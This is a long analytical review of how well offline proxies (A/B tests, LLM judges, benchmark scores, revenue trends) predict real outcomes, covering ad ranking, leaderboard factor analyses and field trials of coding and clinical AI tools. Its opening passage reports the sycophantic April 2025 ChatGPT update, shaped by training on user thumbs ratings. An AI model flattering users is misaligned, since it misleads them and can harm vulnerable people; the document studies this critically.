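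The A/B test was not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and thumbs ratings had also helped train the new version. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, that tendency would shape the model and then improve its test results. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because users may really have preferred the new version even if it wasn't good for them.

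Longer-term measures may also fail to detect sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, that version of the model did well in A/B tests because users came back more often, while the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If this second-hand account is right, tracking return visits would not have revealed the problem either, perhaps because people return to a chatbot that flatters them for the same reason that they rate it highly.

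Small A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. The Times investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though not necessarily because of this update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a hundred times as many cases would be about one per 100,000 users. A test on a few thousand people would probably include no such cases.

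The expert testers' doubts were justified this time, but the episode is limited evidence for relying on such testers because OpenAI hasn't published how often they had similar doubts about releases that turned out well. OpenAI also gave no figures from the evaluations or A/B tests, so other companies can't tell how large the apparent improvement was.

### Judging advertisements before showing them

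*LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with clicks and purchases at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The judge compares each candidate product for a person's ads with products the person has viewed or bought, and labels it as an exact match, similar, a substitute, complementary or irrelevant. A candidate counts as relevant if it matches enough of the person's past interests, with purchases counting for more than views. The offline score is the share of candidates that count as relevant.

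They then A/B tested four changes to the systems that select candidates. Two systems find products with similar content, and two learn from what people engage with.

| Change | Judged relevance | Click-through | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based model 1 | +37% | +0.15% | +1.5% |
| Content-based model 2 | +50% | +0.21% | +5.0% |
| Engagement-based model 1 | +17% | +0.35% | +2.6% |
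| Engagement-based model 2 | +15% | +0.21% | +2.2% |

All four changes produced statistically significant live gains, so the judge predicted the direction correctly each time. But a judge that approved every change would have done just as well. Snap would have to include harmful changes in the comparison to test whether the judge can identify them.

The size of the offline gain did not predict the size of the live gain well. Across the four changes, judged relevance had a correlation of −0.54 with click-through and 0.57 with conversions, but neither figure is reliable with so few points. The engagement-based models also included adjustments to suit a later ranking stage, which could increase clicks without making the candidates more relevant.

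Zhang and colleagues compare six methods for selecting candidates and report a much higher correlation, 0.97, between the judge's ratings and the share of selected products that people went on to buy. With only six methods, the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to nearly 1. The result depends heavily on the two best methods, and the correlation among the other four is only 0.13. People bought the best method's products over 1,000 times as often as randomly selected ones, and the second-best method's about 110 times as often. The best method mostly shows people products they have already looked at, which the judge would naturally rate as relevant. The judge can therefore distinguish excellent methods from poor ones, but there is little evidence that it can rank methods of similar quality.

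In a day-by-day comparison of two methods over 30 days, correlations with three purchase measures ranged from 0.29 to 0.50. Even these may be too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same data to choose how many matches a product needs to count as relevant.

### How the live studies compare

In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used a much larger record of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. They trained a language model to imitate shoppers, let it browse the recommendations from each test, and compared how many pages it visited with how many real users had visited. The simulated and real rankings by page visits were positively correlated, more strongly than with earlier simulators. But page visits are an ambiguous outcome, since people may visit more pages because they are interested or because they can't find what they want.

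| Product | Changes with live results | Live outcome | Length of live tests | Trained on the proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot, past versions | 10 | Hearts | Not reported | No |
| Meta's chatbot, heart-trained versions | 2 | Hearts | Not reported | Yes |
| Nubank's card agent | 10 | Satisfaction, self-service | Not reported | No, but the team fixed failures that the judges found |
| JD.com, reward on all examples | 1 | Page views, clicks, time spent | 15 days | Yes |
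| JD.com, reward on selected examples | 1 | Page views, clicks, time spent | 8 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 update | 1 | Ratings, preferences, usage | Not reported | Partly, on users' ratings |
| Snap's advertisements | 4 | Clicks, conversions | Up to 14 days | No |
| Food recommendation platform | 55 | Pages visited | Not reported | No |

The larger samples all come from systems that developers had not trained on the proxy. Where developers did train on it, each study has live results for only one or two changes. The high correlations are therefore of little use for predicting what will happen when a company trains on a reward model. To predict that, the company would need to live-test a series of trained versions and measure an outcome not used in the training.

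The correlations are also hard to compare. Correcting them for noise requires the standard errors of both the offline and the live effects, and none of these studies published both for the changes it compared. Companies also choose which comparisons to publish, and they have little reason to publish those in which the judge failed to predict live results.

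## Comparisons across many models: benchmark scores and economic measures

Public leaderboards cover hundreds of models, while a live product test covers a handful of versions of one system. Researchers can therefore use leaderboards to test whether models with higher general scores also do better at work-like tasks, by correlating the two kinds of score across models. But newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so almost any two measures will correlate.

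### GDPval as a stand-in for paid work

Companies rarely publish how well many models did the same job for real customers, so most of these studies try to predict scores on another benchmark that resembles paid work. The best-known such benchmark is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and must produce finished work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Experts in the same occupation then compare it with a human's version, without labels showing which is which. On a subset of 220 tasks, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time.

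GDPval is closer to real work than an exam is, but each task comes fully specified and the model can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that require personal data, a company's own software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) used simulated workers to estimate how much time a chatbot could save in every US occupation. Apart from inherent limits such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles it found were privacy and proprietary systems. GDPval therefore excludes two of the factors most likely to make a model that scores well perform poorly at a bank.

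GDPval is also expensive to produce. Wan and colleagues estimate that its tasks cost more than $500,000, while their own questions, which a language model wrote, cost less than $1,000. They tested ten models on questions for 43 of GDPval's occupations and report that the results predict GDPval scores better than generic benchmarks do. With ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so it is hard to show that one predictor is better than another.

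### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, used a much larger sample, a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The leaderboard's operator runs every model through the same tests. Zhu treated each model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, as a separate configuration, and had 421 configurations after excluding those with too few scores. The main results use only the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

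Four of the benchmarks are economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ²-Bench (using tools to help simulated customers) and τ³-Banking (multi-step banking requests). The other eight cover scientific knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

Zhu first used *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. If economic benchmarks measure a separate capability, they should form their own factor. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared the real scores with random numbers. The 12 standardised benchmarks have 12 units of variation in total. The first factor accounts for 9.53 units, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The second accounts for only 0.91, below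 its threshold of 1.57. Zhu therefore kept one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

This is weaker evidence against a separate economic capability than it seems, because the test can miss one. Suppose the four economic benchmarks correlate at 0.85 with one another, the other eight also correlate at 0.85 with one another, and the correlation between the two groups is 0.70. The groups are clearly distinct, but the second pattern would account for only 0.94 units, too little for the test to detect. The test would detect the two groups only if the correlation between them fell to about 0.58.

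Zhu's second test checks whether several factors predict scores on an economic benchmark better than a single average does. Zhu leaves out one benchmark, summarises the other eleven, and uses the summary to predict the left-out scores of models that were not used to fit the prediction. The table shows the average result for the four economic benchmarks.

| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation predicted |
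|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| First factor only | 11% |
| Average of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus date, size and other details | 80% |

Using three factors instead of the simple average reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four economic benchmarks, but not for τ²-Bench.

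The two tests whose disagreement Zhu presents as the main finding check for different things and set very different standards. The structural test requires a second factor strong enough to stand out from random data, which is difficult with 96 models, while the predictive test requires only a small, consistent improvement. A school might find that average grades predict physics results well, and that giving maths extra weight improves the prediction slightly. That would be a reason to report maths separately, but it wouldn't show that physics is a separate ability.

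Using three factors also improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more (0.048 on average), so the gain isn't specific to economic benchmarks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the data, along with Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to Terminal-Bench v2.1. Some of the gain may come from giving these similar benchmarks more weight. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test. The gain appears with linear methods, which fit the data best, but reverses with methods based on decision trees.

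A plain average of other benchmarks predicts 77% of the variation in economic scores, which matters more to someone choosing a proxy than the extra four points. A leaderboard's economic column therefore adds less new information than its name suggests.

### Holding release date and size fixed

Much of that agreement could reflect when the models were released. Release date explains about half the variance in Zhu's first factor (R² = 0.505). To remove this trend, Zhu regressed each of the twelve benchmarks on release date and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. With three factors extracted, the first factor then accounted for 59.6% of the variation the benchmarks have in common, down from 74.5%.

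The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, which reduced the sample from 96 to 89, the first factor's original share rose to 90.2% and the fall grew to 24.1 points. Because removing seven rows changes the estimate this much, we can't use it to determine how much of general capability is a time trend. The qualitative result is more stable. The structural test still finds one factor after the adjustment, so benchmark scores are correlated for reasons other than a shared linear time trend.

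The predictive test used unadjusted scores, but the table gives some indication of how much scores add to release date as a predictor. Date and size leave 54% of the variation in economic scores unexplained, while the average of other benchmarks leaves 23%. The average explains more than half of the variation that date and size leave unexplained. However, developers mostly don't publish the size of the newest models, so some of this advantage could still come from size. Zhu recommends that buyers compare models released around the same time, but does not report how well the average predicts economic scores among such models.

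Size is easier to study in open models, whose parameter counts are public. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 of them on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. To adjust for size, Kearns fitted a curve relating each subtask's scores to model size, then correlated the differences between the actual scores and the curve. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

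If size were equally related to every subtask, it would have to account for about 31% of the variation in each to produce that fall. This rough estimate is within the 12% to 52% that Kearns's curves accounted for. Size explains a good part of the agreement between subtasks, but the remaining correlation of 0.48 is substantial. The 4,395 models share only 64 architectures, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

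Kearns also found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size, with an R² of 0.474. In a new statistical model that included size and allowed for curved relationships, the largest factor explained only 41%. A version with the same curved relationships but no information about size also gave 41%, so the fall came from allowing for curves rather than from including size. Zhu had used the fall from 72% to 41% to set a threshold of 15 points for the effect of release date, and later acknowledged having misread it. The fall for release date was 14.9 points, but narrowly missing the threshold matters little because the threshold had no sound basis.

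### Benchmarks with the same label

If benchmarks measure what their names suggest, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Agreement between measures of the same thing is *convergent validity*, and weaker agreement between measures of different things is *discriminant validity*. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were unreliable and grouped the rest by the concept each was meant to measure.

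Capability benchmarks of the same concept ranked models similarly, but reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often agreed with each other just as closely. Desai and colleagues confirmed this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they compared predictions based on one ability per model with predictions based on two, one for each benchmark. When a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, using two abilities raised the AUC by only 0.011, about the same as for two capability benchmarks with the same label (0.012).

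Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Two benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often had correlations near or below zero. Both may still be well made, since safety can mean several things that needn't go together. But a team that validates a proxy against one refusal benchmark can't assume the proxy is valid for refusal in general.

Some safety benchmarks also correlate with capability. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another, though the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. For example, one question in BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" either because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated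 more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too, and predicting both scores required two separate abilities.

Benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, also agreed more than others did, and a shared format predicted agreement more strongly than a shared concept. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks scored by an LLM judge and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher agreement. Shared error can therefore affect comparisons of whole benchmarks as well as of single replies.

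Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, and their open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Size could therefore explain part of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge. Their findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024, so a simple time trend is a less likely explanation.

### Revenue, price and usage

Some comparisons relate benchmark scores to economic measures rather than to other tests. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observed that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group used this relationship as one of three ways to forecast when AI will automate coding.

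Epoch AI, which publishes the index, finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Futures Project puts the current rate at 15 points a year and says that Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years. Together, those two rates imply tenfold revenue growth per 15 points, whether or not higher scores cause higher revenue. Anything else that grew tenfold a year would have the same relation to the index.

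The distinction matters once one trend changes. If growth in the index halved to 7.5 points a year, we would expect revenue to multiply by about 3.2 each year based on the index, but still by ten based on the calendar. Past data fit both forecasts almost equally well, so they can't show which is right. The AI Futures Project prefers the index because it can reflect events such as a slowdown in building data centres. This preference is reasonable, but it assumes that revenue follows capability, which the trend can't establish.

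The figure is even less useful for comparing individual models. Taken literally, it implies that a company whose model scores three points higher should earn 58% more. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 is wider than three points, so uncertainty in the score alone would correspond to a revenue difference of more than 60%. The AI Futures Project also warns that the relation ignores profit margins and how much computing power companies devote to serving customers, and that it may not be exponential. For these reasons, the project expects revenue growth to slow, and uses a current growth rate of five to seven times a year.

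Models with higher scores also tend to have higher prices. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in 20 models, found a correlation of 0.78 between a model's factual score and the logarithm of its price (0.76 for open models and 0.67 for closed ones). But developers set prices, and larger models cost more to run and usually know more, so size could produce much of this correlation. There are also large exceptions, such as GPT-5 Mini, which cost nearly five times as much as DeepSeek V3.2 but scored about the same (0.292 compared with 0.296).

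*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, found that usage barely varied with price across models. It estimates that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, and concludes that customers are not very sensitive to price. A comparison across models can't support that conclusion on its own, because better models may both cost more and attract more customers, which could hide a strong effect of price.

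A high score doesn't guarantee use either. Wan and colleagues predicted substantial time savings for some tasks, but 79% of those tasks had low recorded usage of Anthropic's Claude. They suggest that adoption lags behind potential. Their simulated workers may also save more time than real ones would.

### When a shared trend is good enough

The best defence of these comparisons is that many decisions don't require knowing a causal effect. Suppose the bank wants to narrow 400 models down to five before testing them with customers. It needs high scores to pick out models that are good at banking tasks, whether they are good because they are new, large or well trained. A shared trend helps with this. The comparisons are also easy to make. Zhu needed only a saved copy of a public web page, while an A/B test of 400 chatbots would be impossible for most companies.

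Forecasters can use a shared trend for the same reason. If newer models keep improving at exams and economic tasks together, exam scores will continue to predict economic scores, whatever links them. The forecast fails when the two stop improving together, for example because developers start training on problems that resemble one benchmark. Forecasts of amounts are also less robust than rankings. Zhu describes a price index for AI services. Removing benchmarks suspected of leaking into training data left the index's ranking of models almost unchanged (rank correlation 0.998) but shifted its trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

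A developer can't rely on a correlation across leaderboard models to predict the effect of a particular change. The models differ in size, data and training all at once, so the correlation describes what tends to happen when everything improves together. If the bank trained its chatbot on physics problems and its science score rose by ten points, the bank would have no good reason, based on the leaderboard, to expect more resolved complaints.

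A change can also make a model's work more useful without changing its general benchmark scores. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work and look at images of its finished files. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred the model's work about five percentage points more often. The underlying model had not changed, so its score on a leaderboard that tests every model in one standard way would have stayed the same.

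## Field trials: test scores against results in real work

A *field trial* measures what happens when people use an AI system in their work, usually by comparing them with people who work without it. It can show whether a system that does well on a test also saves developers time or improves patients' health. Most of the detailed evidence comes from software and medicine, where the measured benefit has usually been smaller than the test scores suggested.

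### Experienced developers in early 2025

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automated tests check whether it works. The best models in early 2025 could solve 40% to 52% of the issues, according to the research organisation METR (2026) in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Such models seemed likely to save developers a lot of time.

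Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

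Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Machine learning experts had predicted a 38% cut and economists 39%. A company that validated a benchmark by asking developers how much time AI saved them could therefore conclude that AI sped up work it had actually slowed down.

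The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code or finished changes lack this protection, since AI can make code longer or lead people to split work into smaller pieces. But the trial covers a narrow kind of work. The developers worked on projects they already knew well, which had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Becker and colleagues caution that the same tools may be useful in many other settings.

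### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were often missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In a survey, 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

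Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut the time needed by 5% on seven of them and by 60% on the other three. The overall saving would be 21.5%, but if the developer submits only the seven tasks with the smaller saving, the measured saving will be 5%. Randomisation can't correct this because it happens after the developer has chosen the tasks.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the same data and estimates an overall speedup of about 6%. That estimate rises to about 20% under assumptions about the missing cases that the author deliberately set high.

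The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the trial because they felt too important or daunting to do without AI, along with large, open-ended ones that were hard to define. As AI tools become more useful, developers will probably hold back more tasks, so this kind of trial will get worse at measuring the tools' benefit.

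### Passing the tests and getting merged

A *pull request*, or PR, is a proposed change to a project's code that maintainers review before merging it. METR asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

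The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviews were. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

The adjusted score was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, so maintainers would have merged about 21%, or 31% after the adjustment.

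METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the baseline, which rests on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human work could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The gap clearly exists, but the standard error understates the uncertainty in its size.

Some patches were rejected only for poor style, but others broke other code or did not fix the issue, so the tests had missed some serious faults. However, each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get feedback and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

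Stricter standards can turn a time saving into a loss. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer first spends 45 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, then does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. If the AI succeeds with probability p:

expected time = 45 + 120 × (1 − p)

If half the AI's patches are good enough, the expected time is 105 minutes, 12.5% less than working by hand. If maintainers' standards cut that share to a quarter, the expected time rises to 135 minutes, 12.5% more than working by hand. METR suggests that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments makes the slowdown in its 2025 trial perhaps slightly less surprising. METR seems right to be cautious, because the two studies covered different people and mostly different kinds of work.

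The benchmark has also become less reliable since then. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. If so, the gap for newer models could be larger than the one METR measured.

### More code, but few extra releases

Larger studies have used records of ordinary work, without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

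Other changes at the company could explain part of that rise. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to other developers at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Most of this estimate comes from an association between output and accumulated use of AI, but developers who write more code also accumulate more use. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

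The gain also varied with the age of the code. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that was not statistically significant. The volunteers in METR's first trial worked on large, mature projects, so the two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest.

A count of pull requests is itself a proxy, and at this company it had become a target. He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work to raise the count, but found that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The clearest downside was in review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier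 ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't detect code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked work through stages closer to the customer. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and compared each AI user with a similarly active developer one year earlier. The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have produced.

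| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. AI can write code quickly, but people still have to review it and manage releases. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Their model has several stages, but a single stage with equally weighted inputs is enough to show the effect:

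output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code, H is human effort, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to 1.26. To release much more, the team would need more human effort or a way to automate the later steps.

Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Either way, a coding benchmark could predict commits well but barely predict app use, so a validation study's result would depend heavily on which outcome it measured.

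### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a randomised trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues had members of the public use chatbots to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results to find where the chatbots' advantage disappeared.

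| What was tested | Correct condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, complete description written by doctors | 95% |
| Model alone, single question written by a user | 83% |
| Model in a conversation with a user | 64% |
| User's own answer after using the chatbot | 34% |

Users also chose the right next step, such as going to hospital or treating themselves at home, 44% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone. People with a chatbot did no better on either measure than people without one.

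The first 12 points are lost because users may leave out or misreport details that a doctor would include. Moving from one question to a conversation accounts for another 19 points. A better benchmark could detect both losses by using questions and conversations from real users. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to what users did with the chatbot's answers, which no test of the model alone can measure.

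This breakdown is approximate because the sizes of the first two losses depend on the order in which the analyst makes the changes, and the last 30 points are a remainder that includes anything else that differed in the trial. But these problems are too small to explain the overall gap. The models could already give the right answer in nearly every scenario, so more medical knowledge could have helped users very little.

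The bank's stored test questions could have the same flaw if staff tidied them up. Customers may not mention that they have two accounts, or may stop reading before the chatbot reaches the answer.

### Clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria

Professionals may be better able to use good advice. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It uses GPT-4o and shows a red, yellow or green signal depending on how serious a possible error is. Clinicians must read a red alert before they continue, but they make the final decision.

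Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The apparent benefit was smaller the further the measure was from the model:

| Measure | Result with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors, judged by GPT-4.1 | 22% fewer |
| Treatment errors, judged by physicians | 13% fewer |
| Patients not feeling better at follow-up | 3.8%, compared with 4.3% without it |

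The difference in how patients felt was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and the physicians both assessed written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce apparent errors without changing the care. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors (32%), where a clinician may have asked the question but not written down the answer. Care may still have improved, but the reliance on notes is a good reason to want outcomes measured without them.

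*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such outcomes from a randomised trial at Penda's clinics. From April to July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Expert reviewers again preferred the AI-assisted notes, and the odds that they rated a treatment plan as appropriate were 1.71 times as high in the AI group (95% interval 1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

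Adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08. This estimate favours the tool, although the raw percentages do not. The trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so the mix of clinics differed between groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the group without AI, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at the clinics with more AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

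An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be worthwhile for a tool that costs four cents per patient. With about 4,700 patients in each group, the trial would fail to detect a benefit of that size more than half the time. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% requires about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician are more alike than other patients.

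Clinicians also did not always act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. A test of the alerts alone would therefore have overstated how much they could change treatment.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Nigeria, used physicians and laboratory tests to avoid relying on notes. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. According to Raman and colleagues, health workers reconsidered their plans and thought more highly of the notes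 written with AI, but they did not get better at deciding which patients needed tests.

### Novices in a laboratory and agents doing research

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in biology with 153 novices, some of whom had access to language models from mid-2025. On the main measure of success, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

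The 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. AI could have cut the odds of success by 80% or tripled them. A large absolute gain is unlikely, since a true success rate above about 13% with AI would rarely produce only four successes. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't enable most novices to do the work, but it doesn't show that they had no effect.

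In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two research projects. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. As with the patches in METR's review, technically working output was not enough to satisfy an expert. Two projects can illustrate this gap but are too few to measure it, and researchers may also judge other approaches to their own question harshly.

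### How quickly the results go out of date

Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and the journal accepted their paper in June 2026. Michigan Public (2026) covered the results that July, a year after enrollment ended. Korom and colleagues noted in July 2025 that better models than GPT-4o had already come out since their study. The developer who wrote about METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite its result three months later.

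Disappointing results from 2025 are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. METR's follow-up supports this. In the first trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it. In the second, they took 0.82 times as long for the returning developers, so the ratio fell by 31%. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. The second result alone is compatible with no benefit from AI, but the two results together suggest that something improved. Better models may not be the whole explanation, because only ten of the 16 developers returned and the tasks and pay had changed.

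Records of ordinary work can't isolate the effect of newer models either. He and colleagues looked for jumps in output after three model releases. As a check, they tested August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent effect just as large. Output was rising throughout the period as developers used AI more, so the researchers could not attribute the gain to any particular model.

Some causes of the gap may also persist as models improve. Better models can ask patients about missing symptoms or review each other's code, but patients still decide whether to follow advice, and companies may still want people to approve releases. Anyone who dismisses the older trials needs evidence that these problems have shrunk. Higher benchmark scores are not enough, because scores were already high in the trials that went badly.

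### What one trial can show about a score

Most of these trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Like a single A/B test, such a trial can show that a model with a high score didn't help in one case, but not whether a model with a different score would have done better or worse.

METR's review of patches comes closer because it covered five models with different scores. Both test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates rose over time, but acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly (standard error 5.5). The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR included only models that were the best at their release. The tests may therefore be a reasonable guide to which model is better while greatly overstating how much of its work people would accept.

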